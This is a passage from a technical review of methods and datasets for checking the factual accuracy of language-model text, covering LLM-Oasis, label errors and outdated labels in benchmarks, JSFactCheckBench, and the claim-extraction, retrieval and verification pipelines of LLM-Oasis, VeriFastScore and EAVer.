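For the gold set, Scirè and colleagues kept only material that no annotator had marked as wrong at any step. A factual passage needed a valid list of claims and a correct paraphrase, and a falsified passage also needed a successful falsification. Elsewhere the paper says majority votes settled disagreements, which is a looser rule, but doesn't explain how the two rules are compatible.

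The set can be used for two tasks, whole-passage evaluation and claim verification. In claim verification, the system receives one original or falsified claim, along with the factual passage as evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This tests faithfulness to one short paragraph and involves no search. Neither task uses the original Wikipedia text.

The paper reports about 2,000 examples in the whole-passage set, but Babelscape, the company behind the dataset, lists about 1,710 passages and 2,660 claims on its *LLM-Oasis* page. If the linguists used the same 1,750 source passages at every step, they started with 3,500 generated passages and kept about half.

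Filtering this strict makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes a larger share of the passages with many claims, because each claim is another chance to fail. At an error rate of 3.2% per claim, 88% of passages with 4 claims would pass the extraction check, compared with 68% of those with 12. The gold set therefore probably has shorter and simpler passages than the silver data.

Conditional sentences and borderline falsifications are also likely to be rarer in the gold set, because GPT-4 and the linguists had trouble with them. Real model answers contain plenty of both, so an evaluator may do worse on those answers than its score on the gold set suggests.

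The filter also breaks up matched pairs. If the linguists rejected only the falsified passage, its factual partner could stay in the set without it. Anyone who wants to score an evaluator on complete pairs would first have to find the pairs for which both passages are still in the set.

### Label errors in other gold sets

People make mistakes even when they check every example. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for wrong labels in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-verification benchmarks. Each example has a document, a statement, and a label for whether the document supports the statement.

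Four language models judged every example. Where a model disagreed with the human label, the researchers used three further prompts to have a model assess its reasoning for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Two researchers then read each of the 344 examples whose reasoning passed all three checks. They found that 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of all 1,749 examples), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the models were wrong on the other 68.

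Many of the ambiguous examples depended on what a reader is expected to know. One statement could count as supported only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Other examples were ambiguous because of vague wording, incomplete documents or rounding.

Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous examples and scored nine evaluators again. The table shows the top five by macro F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported statements:

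| Evaluator | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1st, unchanged |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3rd to 2nd |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4th to 3rd |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5th to 4th |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2nd to 5th |

Random label errors would not be expected to reorder evaluators. If a is an evaluator's true accuracy and m is the share of labels that are wrong, then:

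**Measured accuracy = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × m**

With 6.7% of labels wrong, an evaluator that is right 90% of the time would score 84.6%, and one that is right 80% of the time would score 76.0%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8.7, but the order stays the same. The order could change only by chance or if the label errors favoured one evaluator over another.

The cleaning method may have favoured some evaluators. It could find a wrong label only where a large general-purpose model disagreed with it, so the corrections probably helped other general-purpose models more than MiniCheck, a small model trained for this one task. Seo and colleagues left the four models that flagged the examples out of the comparison, which removes those models' direct advantage, but the other general-purpose models still resemble them. The method would also have missed any errors that the annotators and all four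 models shared.

They warn against applying the combined 16% to the full benchmarks. A model had already discarded about 42% of the original examples because their statements were unclear or impossible to verify.

Annotators also overlook errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) started with human explanations of errors from an earlier dataset and used a language model to suggest errors that people had missed. After the researchers reviewed the suggestions, the number of recorded errors rose 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Before that correction, an evaluator that found one of the missing errors would have been penalized.

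Agreement between annotators cannot reveal an error that they all miss. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore tested annotators with hidden items whose answers were already known. The annotators were PhD-level specialists who checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, and the researchers had injected errors into four in five of those. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

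The experts' accuracy rose to 90.9% when they acted as auditors instead. A model that disagrees with the current label must submit evidence, and an expert compares its case with the existing explanation. If the model's case is better, the label changes. The researchers repeated this over four rounds with increasingly capable models, and scored each new model only after the dispute had been settled. An expert could still accept a persuasive but wrong argument, so the hidden items remain necessary.

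The 60.8% figure doesn't apply to LLM-Oasis, because its linguists compared short texts side by side, while checking a research report can take hours of reading. But it would have been easy to add a hidden test of fifty altered claims, some only reworded with synonyms and some made false, to show how often the linguists caught a failed falsification.

### Labels that age

A correct label can also become wrong when the world changes. Scirè and colleagues expect this to affect mainly the factual passages, since a false statement usually stays false. The outdated labels would then penalise evaluators with more current knowledge. If 6% of the factual passages had gone out of date, an evaluator with perfect current knowledge would score 94% on them and 100% on the falsified ones, for a balanced accuracy of 97%, while an evaluator that relied on an old copy of Wikipedia could score 100%.

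Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured the effect in five popular question-answering benchmarks. They selected the questions whose answers can change, searched the web for current answers and compared them with the benchmark answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the benchmark answers to these questions no longer matched. One benchmark from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India had overtaken it. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong 17–24% of the time.

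These percentages cover only the time-sensitive questions in each benchmark. They are somewhat uncertain because the search returned the right answer in only about 90% of the cases people checked. A benchmark's age did not predict its share of outdated answers well. Natural Questions, from 2019, had the lowest share, below that of a benchmark released four years later.

Labels in LLM-Oasis may be fairly likely to go out of date, since its pages were the most visited of 2023, and popular pages often cover living people, companies and recent events. Scirè and colleagues plan to update the dataset with newer copies of Wikipedia. A simpler precaution is to store the date on which each label was correct and give that date to the evaluator.

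### JSFactCheckBench: labels for real answers

A gold set built from real model answers avoids injected errors, but people then have to find the real ones. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2024) labels such answers by claim, by sentence and by whole document. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese dataset that also specifies the date, the permitted sources and the importance of each claim.

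The researchers took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Eleven language models generated 170 answers, which a program split into claims. After removing duplicates and unreadable claims, they had 1,913 claims.

For evidence, they listed 1,397 approved web domains, including government bodies, newspapers, listed companies and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites. They excluded two fact-checking sites because an evaluator could copy a published verdict from them. A search then collected up to ten pages per claim, and all three annotators worked from the same pages. Each annotator read the question and the full answer, then labelled the claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo as of the date the pages were collected.

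About 49% of the claims were Supported, 13% Refuted and 29% NotEnoughInfo, while the remaining 9% were opinions or other statements that nobody could verify. Only two claims had no approved page, so NotEnoughInfo usually meant that the annotators had found relevant pages but could not settle the claim from them.

Labelling each claim took nine minutes across the three annotators and cost about $7.50. At 11.3 claims per answer, that is roughly $85 per answer, while GPT-4 generated a pair of LLM-Oasis passages for 2.5 cents. Much of the difference arises because the location of an injected error is known from the start.

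To test the labels, two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and their factuality labels matched each other and the originals on 94% of them. They saw the passage that the first annotators had relied on, so the check shows how consistently people interpret the same evidence, but not whether a new search would find better evidence. With only 50 claims, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-80s to the high 90s.

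Niwa and colleagues also had the annotators mark whether each claim answers the question directly (main), adds related information (supplementary) or is irrelevant. For the ambulance question, "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" is a main claim, and it is false. A remark about hospital charges would be supplementary. They then gave six models each claim with a long extract from the page that the annotators had cited:

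| Model | Accuracy, all claims | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.1% | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 74.1% | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 74.1% | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 69.9% | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 64.8% | 56.3% | 68.7% |

Every model was less accurate on main claims than on supplementary ones, and the gap was statistically significant for Sonnet 5, Mistral-Nemo-Ja and Llama-3.1-Swallow. Both types of claim have almost the same mix of labels, so the mix doesn't explain the gap. One possible reason is that the questions came from misleading posts, which makes the direct answer the disputed part. The gap is hard to see in the overall score because supplementary claims outnumber main ones by about 2.5 to 1. Sonnet 5 has the highest overall accuracy but the lowest accuracy on main claims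 among the top four models.

Stating the reference time had a smaller effect. It changed macro F1 by at most 6.3 points, and the change was significant for only three of the six models. Adding the question and full answer, which the annotators had also seen, hurt the performance of the four smaller models far more. For instance, when LLM-jp-4 had the deciding passage, it labelled 54% of claims Supported without the full answer and 93% with it, even though it was told to judge only the target claim. It seems to have treated the surrounding text as evidence, which is a serious fault in a model meant to judge whole passages.

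With only 70 main claims labelled Refuted, the dataset is too small to rank evaluators finely on the errors that matter most. But its importance labels can distinguish an answer that is wrong about the question from one that is wrong about a side detail. LLM-Oasis has no such labels. GPT-4 was told to falsify the most relevant claim in each passage, but the linguists were not asked to check whether it had.

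## Training a pipeline of small models on the pairs

Scirè and colleagues used the Wikipedia passages, claims and matched pairs in LLM-Oasis to train the three small models in their evaluator: a claim extractor, an evidence retriever and a verifier. They trained all three, which have about a billion parameters in total, on a single consumer graphics card. On the gold set, the pipeline has a balanced accuracy of 69.2%, about one percentage point above GPT-4o with the same evidence.

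### The claim extractor

The extractor is T5-base, a model that turns one text into another. Each training example pairs an original Wikipedia passage with GPT-4's claims, joined into one string. There are about 67,000 examples for training and 4,000 for validation. Training makes GPT-4's list as probable as possible, one token at a time:

**P(list | passage) = product over all k of P(token k | passage, tokens before k)**

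T5 thus learns to imitate GPT-4's splitting and costs much less to run, but it can also pick up GPT-4's mistakes. If T5 also turns hypothetical statements into flat claims, as GPT-4 did with the one about interest rates, the verifier may correctly reject such a claim, and the pipeline will then wrongly reject a true passage. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of decompose-then-verify, because even perfect checking can give the wrong verdict after a bad split.

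Scirè and colleagues measured the quality of the extracted claims by matching each one to the most similar linguist-approved claim, then matching each approved claim to the most similar extracted one. The average similarity was 0.68 in one direction and 0.64 in the other by ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, for an F1 of 0.66. The F1 was 0.94 by BERTScore, which compares meanings using a language model's internal representations.

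These scores reveal little about the errors that matter here. "The majority of the forest is contained within Peru" shares eight of its nine words with the same sentence about Brazil, so ROUGE-1 would give the pair 0.89, well above the extractor's average. An extractor that changed Peru back to Brazil would hide the only error in the passage and barely lower its score. T5 might do this because it was trained only on original passages, which are true. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, guard against such silent corrections by instructing their extractor to copy the text's wording. A builder using LLM-Oasis could also add the falsified passages to the extractor's training data, each paired with the list of claims that includes the false one.

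### The evidence retriever

The retriever is E5-base, a model that converts a text into a vector, or list of numbers. It scores a passage as evidence for a claim by taking the dot product of their vectors, which means multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. A higher score means a better match.

For training, Scirè and colleagues paired every claim, including the falsified one, with the original passage, the factual passage and the falsified passage. The Amazon example has five extracted claims and one falsified claim, so it gives 18 pairs. In many of these, the passage contradicts the claim. This is deliberate, because the retriever has to find evidence against false claims as well as for true ones.

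The model learns by contrast. In a batch of claims and passages, let cᵢ be the vector of claim i, pᵢ the vector of its own passage, and pⱼ the vector of any passage in the batch, including pᵢ. The loss is:

**L = −Σᵢ log( exp(cᵢ · pᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢ · pⱼ) )**

The fraction is the right passage's share of the total after each score is exponentiated. In an invented batch of three passages, if the right one scores 1 and the others score 1 and 0, its share is 42% and the claim adds 0.86 to the loss. If training raises the right passage's score to 3, its share becomes 84% and the loss falls to 0.17. The other claims' passages serve as the wrong answers, so nobody has to collect those separately.

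Recall at 30 is the share of relevant passages that appear among the 30 highest-scoring ones. Scirè and colleagues compared several models on the validation data:

| Model | Recall at 30 |
|---|---|
| E5-base before this training | 0.52 |
| E5-small | 0.75 |
| BERT-base | 0.85 |
| E5-base | 0.95 |
| E5-large | 0.96 |

E5-base was chosen over E5-large, which scored one point higher but needed far more computation. BERT-base has the same architecture as E5-base but lacks E5's additional pretraining, and it scored ten points lower, so that pretraining accounts for the difference.

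The retriever searched 2.5 million passages, including the original Wikipedia passages behind the validation and gold sets and other passages from the same pages. Because GPT-4 paraphrased the originals, the retriever can't find a word-for-word copy of the text under test, but it can still find the source passage. The recall of 0.95 therefore measures how well the retriever finds evidence that is certain to exist. When an evaluator checks a chatbot's answer about a minor company or last week's news, that evidence may not exist.

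### The verifier and its triplets

The verifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, a 0.4-billion-parameter model that reads a passage and a claim together and chooses one of the three NLI labels. Each training example is a triplet of claim, passage and label. The Amazon pair supplies these, among others:

| Claim | Passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest. | Original | Entail |
| Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest. | Factual | Entail |
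| Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest. | Falsified | Contradict |
| The majority of the forest is contained within Peru. | Original | Contradict |
| The majority of the forest is contained within Peru. | Factual | Contradict |
| The majority of the forest is contained within Peru. | Falsified | Entail |
| Brazil contains 60% of the rainforest. | Another passage from the same page | Neutral |

The four claims that GPT-4 left alone each give two "entail" triplets, one with the original passage and one with the factual passage.

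Using the falsified passage as evidence is a good idea, because the verifier is then trained on the Peru claim with both labels and has to use the passage to tell which applies. But the labels are still not fully balanced. The false claim appears twice as a contradiction and only once as entailed, and the four untouched claims never appear as contradictions. A verifier would therefore still gain some accuracy on these pairs by learning to recognise the kind of claim GPT-4 invents.

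A matched pair contains no neutral examples, so Scirè and colleagues looked for them on the rest of the Wikipedia page. They used an existing NLI model to compare the claim with each passage on the page and kept the passage with the highest probability of being neutral. For the Brazil claim, that might be a paragraph about the forest's insects. Such a passage is a harder example than a random one because it is on the right subject. But it is also the clearest neutral case on the page, so the verifier gets little practice with passages that nearly settle a claim.

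Some of those near misses go into the training data as contradictions. For example, the falsified claim that Einstein developed quantum mechanics is labelled "contradict" against a passage stating that he developed relativity, although the passage is strictly neutral towards the claim. Scirè and colleagues acknowledge that some contradictions may be mislabelled, but accept this because only 1.45% of the falsifications failed the linguists' check. The share of doubtful contradictions could be higher, because the linguists checked whether the altered claim was untrue, not whether the passage contradicted it. The strict label probably helps the verifier catch injected errors, because it trains the verifier to reject a claim that replaces one achievement with another. But the verifier could also reject a true claim about Einstein's work on quantum theory because the evidence mentions only relativity.

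Some "entail" labels are wrong in the opposite way, because the factual passage leaves out details of the claim. For instance, the claim about Yeltsin and the Russian Armed Forces is labeled as entailed by the passage that omits the month. Training on such pairs teaches the verifier to accept details that the evidence doesn't contain.

Applied to the entire dataset, the recipes above give about 2.3 million retriever pairs and 2.4 million triplets, but the paper reports 3.2 million and 3.5 million without explaining the difference. Babelscape also lists only about 52,400 pairs of original and falsified claims for download, while the paper reports 81,275 falsified claims.

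The verifier has a balanced accuracy of 93.3% on the gold set's single-claim task, which supplies the evidence so that no search is needed. Because the evidence is always the factual passage, every falsified claim is labelled False. A verifier that recognised GPT-4's falsehoods from their wording alone would therefore do well, and testing this one without the evidence would show how much of its accuracy comes from such cues.

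### The verification algorithm

To evaluate a new text, the pipeline follows these steps:

1. The extractor lists the claims in the text.
2. For each claim, the retriever returns the 30 best-matching passages in order.
3. The verifier compares the claim with the top passage. "Entail" makes the claim true and "contradict" makes it false, and in both cases the search for that claim ends.
4. After "neutral", the verifier moves on to the next passage.
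5. If all 30 passages are neutral, the claim counts as true.
6. The text is True if every claim is true, and False otherwise.

Suppose the pipeline receives the falsified Amazon passage and every model works correctly. The extractor returns five claims. For each of the first four, the retriever finds the original Wikipedia passage and the verifier returns "entail", so the pipeline labels the claim true. For the fifth, the Peru claim, the top result might be a paragraph about wildlife in Peru, which is neutral. If the original passage comes next, its statement that Brazil contains 60% of the forest contradicts the claim, so the pipeline labels both the claim and the whole passage false.

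The order of the results matters because the first passage that isn't neutral decides the claim. If the top result had said that rainforest covers most of Peru, a verifier could wrongly treat that as equivalent to the claim that most of the rainforest is in Peru. It would then return "entail", and the pipeline would accept the claim without checking the passage about Brazil.

Oukelmoun and colleagues avoid this in their pipeline, HallDetect, which checks a text against a given source document. It compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping chunks of the source, finds the strongest support and the strongest contradiction separately, and subtracts one from the other. A strong contradiction therefore counts wherever it appears. However, the verifier has to read every chunk, while the LLM-Oasis algorithm often stops after one or two.

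### When no evidence settles a claim

By default, step 5 counts a claim as true if no retrieved passage supports or contradicts it, so a made-up claim that the corpus never mentions can pass. An encyclopedia would not normally state that Marie Curie did *not* own a lunar furnace. If a model claims that she did, the verifier may well find 30 neutral passages and accept the claim.

This gap barely affects the score on LLM-Oasis. GPT-4 made each false claim by altering a statement from Wikipedia, and that statement is in the search corpus, so the corpus nearly always has a passage that conflicts with the claim. It may not have one for a false claim in model-written text.

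Rejecting unsettled claims by default would make the pipeline reject true passages whenever the retriever missed the evidence for a claim. If the retriever fails to find the evidence needed to settle 5% of claims, a true passage with the average 8.4 claims has evidence for all of them only 0.95^8.4, or 65%, of the time, so the pipeline would reject about a third of the true passages. The real figure might be lower, since the misses probably cluster in the same passages, but the risk of rejecting so many true passages explains why a builder with an imperfect retriever would choose the lenient default.

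Which mistake is worse depends on the use. Zheng and colleagues, who built EAVer, report the false support rate because accepting an unsupported claim lets it circulate as fact. One compromise is to add a third verdict. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a rule in which a statement is refuted if any of its claims is refuted, "not enough information" if none is refuted but at least one is unresolved, and supported otherwise. A person could then review the unresolved passages. LLM-Oasis has only two labels, so its gold set can't show whether a system uses the third verdict well.

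HallDetect counts unsettled claims as unsupported, but a text containing one can still pass. Such a claim is neither supported nor contradicted to any real degree, so it scores close to zero. HallDetect flags the text if any claim scores zero or less. Otherwise, it subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1 and flags the text if the result is above 0.5. If seven claims score 0.9 and an invented one scores 0.02, the result is 0.44 and the text passes. If the invented claim scores −0.02, the text fails. In a text of this length, whether HallDetect catches an invented claim can therefore depend on a negligible difference between the small probabilities of support and contradiction.

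### The arithmetic of "all claims must pass"

A verifier that is right 93.3% of the time sounds reliable, but the rule in step 6 gives it 8.4 chances per passage to make a mistake. Assume that its errors are independent and equally likely on true and false claims, and that the rest of the pipeline is perfect. A true passage passes only if the verifier accepts every claim:

**0.933^8.4 = 0.56**

A falsified passage gets through only if the verifier accepts the false claim and all 7.4 true ones:

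**0.067 × 0.933^7.4 = 0.04**

The pipeline would accept 56% of true passages and reject 96% of falsified ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 76%. The other 44% of true passages would fail because the verifier would wrongly reject at least one claim. In 40% of falsified passages, the verifier would also flag at least one true claim, and an editor would have to work out which flag was right. For 90% of true passages to pass, the verifier would need to accept 98.8% of true claims.

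Oukelmoun and colleagues found a similar pattern on model-written summaries of news articles. HallDetect, which can label a text unfaithful because of one bad claim, caught 96–100% of the unfaithful summaries, but only 58–64% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. When the same kind of DeBERTa verifier compared each whole summary with its article in one step, it caught 52% of the unfaithful summaries, and 83% of its flags were correct. The two systems also divide the article differently, so splitting into claims may not explain all of the gap. HallDetect's treatment of unsettled claims also makes it stricter than the LLM-Oasis pipeline.

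### Why the real pipeline need not follow the estimate

The 93.3% is an average over true and false claims, and the verifier may be better at one than the other. The table keeps the average fixed and changes the balance:

| True claims accepted | False claims rejected | True passages accepted | Falsified passages rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 88.6% | 84% | 90% | 87% |
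| 93.3% | 93.3% | 56% | 96% | 76% |
| 88.6% | 98.0% | 36% | 99% | 68% |

Verifiers with the same claim-level score can score anywhere from 68% to 87% on whole passages. Mistakes on true claims lower the passage-level score more than mistakes on false ones, because a passage contains so many true claims. A builder tuning a verifier for this rule should therefore make it reject claims less readily, even if it misses a few more false ones.

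Errors are also unlikely to be independent, because a passage full of technical terms may produce several while a simple one produces none. In the extreme case, if all the errors on true claims fell in 6.7% of true passages, the other 93.3% would pass. Clustering raises the estimated share of true passages that pass, and so would a gold set whose passages have fewer claims than average.

The actual score of 69.2% is below the estimate of 76%, and missing evidence is not enough to explain the gap. If the retriever misses the right passage for 5% of claims and the pipeline accepts all of these by default, the estimate falls only to 75%, because accepting is the right answer for every true claim among them. For the same reason, the pipeline's performance can exceed recall, which Scirè and colleagues treat as its upper limit.

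Irrelevant passages are a more likely cause. The single-claim test has none, but in the pipeline the verifier may read several before it reaches the right one. If ten neutral passages come first and the verifier has a 1% chance of mistaking each for a contradiction, it will wrongly reject almost 10% of true claims. That is more than its error rate in the single-claim test. Extraction errors would add to this. Scirè and colleagues also attribute the drop to the length of the evidence, about 4,000 tokens instead of 100. That can explain the results of large models that receive all the passages in one prompt, but not those of the DeBERTa verifier, which reads one passage at a time.

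*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* gives further reason not to predict a final verdict from average claim accuracy. The study used two models to label the parts of complex rumours as true, false or unverified. The language model Qwen3-14B had a macro-F1 of 57% on the parts, and a smaller graph-based network had 46%. When Qwen then classified each whole rumour using these labels and evidence matched to each part, the results were almost equal, at 60% and 58%. The smaller network had labelled parts "unverified" more often, which harmed the final verdict less than a confident mistake. But its results varied widely between runs, so the near tie is weak evidence.

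That leniency would let false passages through under the LLM-Oasis rule. The smaller network identified only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for Qwen. In the rumour study, the model that made the final judgment could still use the evidence to overrule a label. The LLM-Oasis pipeline has no later step to correct the verifier, so if the verifier misses the one false claim, the passage passes unless the verifier also wrongly rejects a true one.

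### The missing comparison

Scirè and colleagues describe LLM-Oasis as a resource for training whole-passage evaluators, but they never trained a model to classify the matched passages as True or False. They used the factual and falsified passages in training only as evidence for or against single claims. It is therefore unknown whether the pipeline does better than a direct classifier trained on the same pairs.

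A builder could fine-tune DeBERTa twice at little expense, once on the passages alone and once with retrieved evidence attached. Babelscape has published about 81,300 factual and 81,200 falsified passages, and each passage's label follows from which set it is in. The first model would show how well falsified passages can be detected from surface clues and remembered facts alone. The second would test the pipeline's design. DeBERTa normally handles about 512 tokens, so the builder would need to include only the top few retrieved passages or use a model with a longer input.

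A direct classifier makes one decision per passage, so small errors on 8.4 claims can't add up to a false alarm. But it might miss one false clause among many true ones, as the whole-summary check did with nearly half of the unfaithful news summaries. That verifier was trained on ordinary NLI data, though, not on passages that differ in a single claim. If a classifier trained on the pairs reached about 69%, the extractor would mainly be useful for showing an editor which claim had failed. A much lower score would be the first direct evidence from LLM-Oasis that splitting passages into claims improves the verdict.

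## Training one model to do the whole evaluation

The LLM-Oasis pipeline trains its extractor, retriever and verifier separately, so none of them can learn to make up for another's mistakes. VeriFastScore and EAVer each use one language model for several of these steps, and EAVer's model also controls the search.

### VeriFastScore: claims and verdicts in one pass

VeriScore, the slower pipeline that VeriFastScore imitates, runs a separate search for each claim. VeriFastScore instead uses each sentence of the response as a search query and pools the results, about 186 snippets (4,000 tokens). A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B reads the response and the snippets together, then writes a list of claims, each marked Supported or Unsupported.

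Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on about 8,900 responses from language models and took the claims and labels from VeriScore. The errors are therefore natural, unlike those in LLM-Oasis, but the labels are silver.

The labels are also based on different evidence from what VeriFastScore is given in use. Only 17% of the web addresses VeriScore found by searching for claims also turn up in the sentence searches, and for about 40% of claims the two searches have no address in common. A claim can therefore be labelled Supported when nothing in the model's input supports it, which would train the model to guess. Rajendhran and colleagues trained first on VeriScore's evidence, then on a mixture of evidence from both searches.

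On test responses with evidence from sentence searches, VeriFastScore gave 66% of VeriScore's claims the same label and 17.6% a different one, and missed 15%. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 when averaged for each of 12 language models, since averaging cancels many of the errors on single texts. VeriFastScore is therefore better suited to ranking models than to deciding whether one text is safe to publish. GPT-4o, prompted with three worked examples, reached a correlation of only 0.33 with VeriScore, mainly because it left out 71% of the claims.

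The model takes 9.5 seconds per response, compared with 83 for VeriScore's models, and searching takes 13.5 seconds instead of 21.4. Based on these averages, the whole process is about 4.5 times faster. The paper reports a speedup of 6.6 times, perhaps because it averages the speedups for individual responses.

The first author also reviewed 401 claims that the model had extracted from 21 responses. The model had invented none of them but had mislabeled 8.5%, usually because it accepted a claim on evidence that only partly matched it. Omissions are more worrying for a whole-passage verdict. The model missed claims in about six of the 21 responses, and in half of those it had extracted claims only from the last few sentences, so a false statement near the start would go unchecked.

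Wang and colleagues tested VeriFastScore independently when they evaluated ElementCheck. VeriFastScore's balanced accuracy was 63–71% on five collections of general text, but only 54–55% on two science benchmarks, which is close to guessing.

Some of these errors may come from the training labels. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) compared VeriScore's labels for 300 claims with those assigned independently by two researchers. Where the researchers agreed with each other, 97% of the claims VeriScore accepted were labeled correctly, but only 65% of those it rejected were. If the same rates held for VeriFastScore's training data, about a third of the Unsupported labels would be wrong. The rates may differ because that data came from different responses and search results.

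### EAVer on one example

EAVer works through a response in one continuous transcript. Suppose it receives this invented answer:

> Albert Einstein was born in Ulm. He won the 1921 Nobel Prize in Physics for his theory of relativity. Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences.

A successful run would go as follows:

1. **Claims and groups.** The model lists three claims and gives each a subject and a confidence level of high, medium or low. The two Einstein claims form one group and the Curie claim another. The model might have high confidence about Ulm and Curie, but only medium confidence about the reason for Einstein's prize.
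2. **Routing.** A group in which every claim has high confidence needs no search. One claim with medium or low confidence triggers a search for its whole group, so the model searches for the Einstein group.
3. **Search.** The model writes a query about Einstein's 1921 prize and pauses. A program runs the search and adds the results to the transcript.
4. **Memo.** The model condenses the results into one line with a document reference, noting that the prize honoured his work on the photoelectric effect.
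5. **Verdicts.** It labels the claim about Ulm supported and the claim about relativity unsupported. It then labels the Curie claim supported from memory.
6. **Answer.** It finishes with a list of all three claims and their labels.

The memo stays in the transcript, so the model could use it to check a later claim about Einstein's prize without searching again. Grouping also puts claims about the same name side by side, which might help the model detect when a biography merges two people. But the model still labels each claim separately, and Zheng and colleagues did not test grouping on merged biographies.

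### Teaching the model when to doubt a claim

Most untrained models accept far too much. Zheng and colleagues measure this with the false support rate:

**False support rate = unsupported claims labelled supported / all unsupported claims**

Before training, Qwen3-8B had a false support rate of 89% on the VeriFastScore data. Access to a search engine wouldn't fix this by itself, because a model that already rates a claim as true can label it without searching. Correct final labels don't show when to search, so the researchers needed complete transcripts for the model to imitate.

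Claude Opus 4.8, the teacher model, wrote the training examples. It received each question and response, along with the correct claims and labels, which came from VeriFastScore's training data and originally from VeriScore. It had to copy the claims exactly, run real searches, write the memos and reach the given labels as if it had not seen them. The search tool covered about 1.1 million passages and returned three at a time.

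A program then discarded any transcript with altered claims, a wrong label, more than eight searches or a search without a memo. To check for leaks, it scanned everything the teacher had written and rejected the transcript if it found a reference to an answer key, hints or supervision. It then replaced the teacher's instructions with the student's, which contain no labels, and scanned again. It also removed any question and response that appeared in the development or test data.

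This left 1,447 transcripts containing 19,334 verdicts, with an average of 2.24 searches each. Twenty human experts inspected a random selection and passed 98% of it, though the paper doesn't report how many they inspected.

The scans detect when the teacher mentions the answers, but not when it uses them without saying so. The teacher was even instructed to consult the labels when setting confidence levels. It could mark a plausible claim "medium" because the claim was labeled false, and a student without the labels can't learn to do that reliably. The teacher also had to reach the given label even when it was wrong, which could teach the student to draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't justify.

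The student's training prompt also includes the approximate number of claims in the response. If the test prompt includes it too, EAVer's claim extraction may look better than it would for a user who doesn't have that number.

### Preference training on the verdict words

A model trained on the transcripts sometimes finds the right evidence but still gives the wrong verdict. To correct this, Zheng and colleagues collected transcripts with such mistakes and paired each with a copy in which they changed only the wrong verdict words. The correction changes "supported" to "unsupported" in 405 of the 794 pairs and does the reverse in the other 389, so the model can't improve simply by rejecting more claims.

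They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two texts. Ordinary DPO scores every token. Their version adds a mask, m, which is 1 for tokens in the verdict words and 0 for everything else. For a transcript y, the score is:

**s(y) = sum over all k of m_k × log P(token k | all text before it)**

Let r(y) be the score from the model in training minus the score from the model it started as. If y⁺ is the corrected transcript and y⁻ the original, the loss is:

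**L = −log σ(β × [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])**

Here σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the strength of the preference. Suppose the correct verdict is "unsupported", and training raises its probability from 30% to 60% while "supported" falls from 70% to 40%. If that verdict is counted once, r(y⁺) is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69, and r(y⁻) is log(0.4/0.7), or −0.56, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63. The model still uses the searches and memos to choose a verdict, but the loss doesn't directly reward changes to them.

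For Qwen2.5-7B, this step lowered the false support rate on the VeriFastScore data from 38.5% to 34.2% and raised macro-F1 from 71.8% to 72.3%. The false support rate also fell for the other two models, but by less.

### EAVer's results

Zheng and colleagues tested EAVer, without the preference step, on held-out VeriFastScore data and on FaStFact-Bench, a collection of model answers with human labels. Rivals included FIRE, a pipeline that keeps searching until it can settle a claim. The search-based pipelines ran on GPT-4.1, while VeriFastScore used its own trained model. The untrained models had no search tool. All scores are percentages, and FSR is the false support rate:

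| System | Searches per response | VeriFastScore data: macro-F1 | VeriFastScore data: FSR | FaStFact-Bench: macro-F1 | FaStFact-Bench: FSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | none | 49.5 | 89.2 | 54.3 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, untrained | none | 65.1 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.8 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 63.4 | 55.5 | 60.9 | 50.3 |
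| FIRE | 37.7 | 63.4 | 64.0 | 69.3 | 48.1 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 70.6 | 38.3 | 65.0 | 36.3 |
| EAVer (Qwen2.5-7B) | 4.2 | 71.8 | 38.5 | 66.0 | 41.2 |
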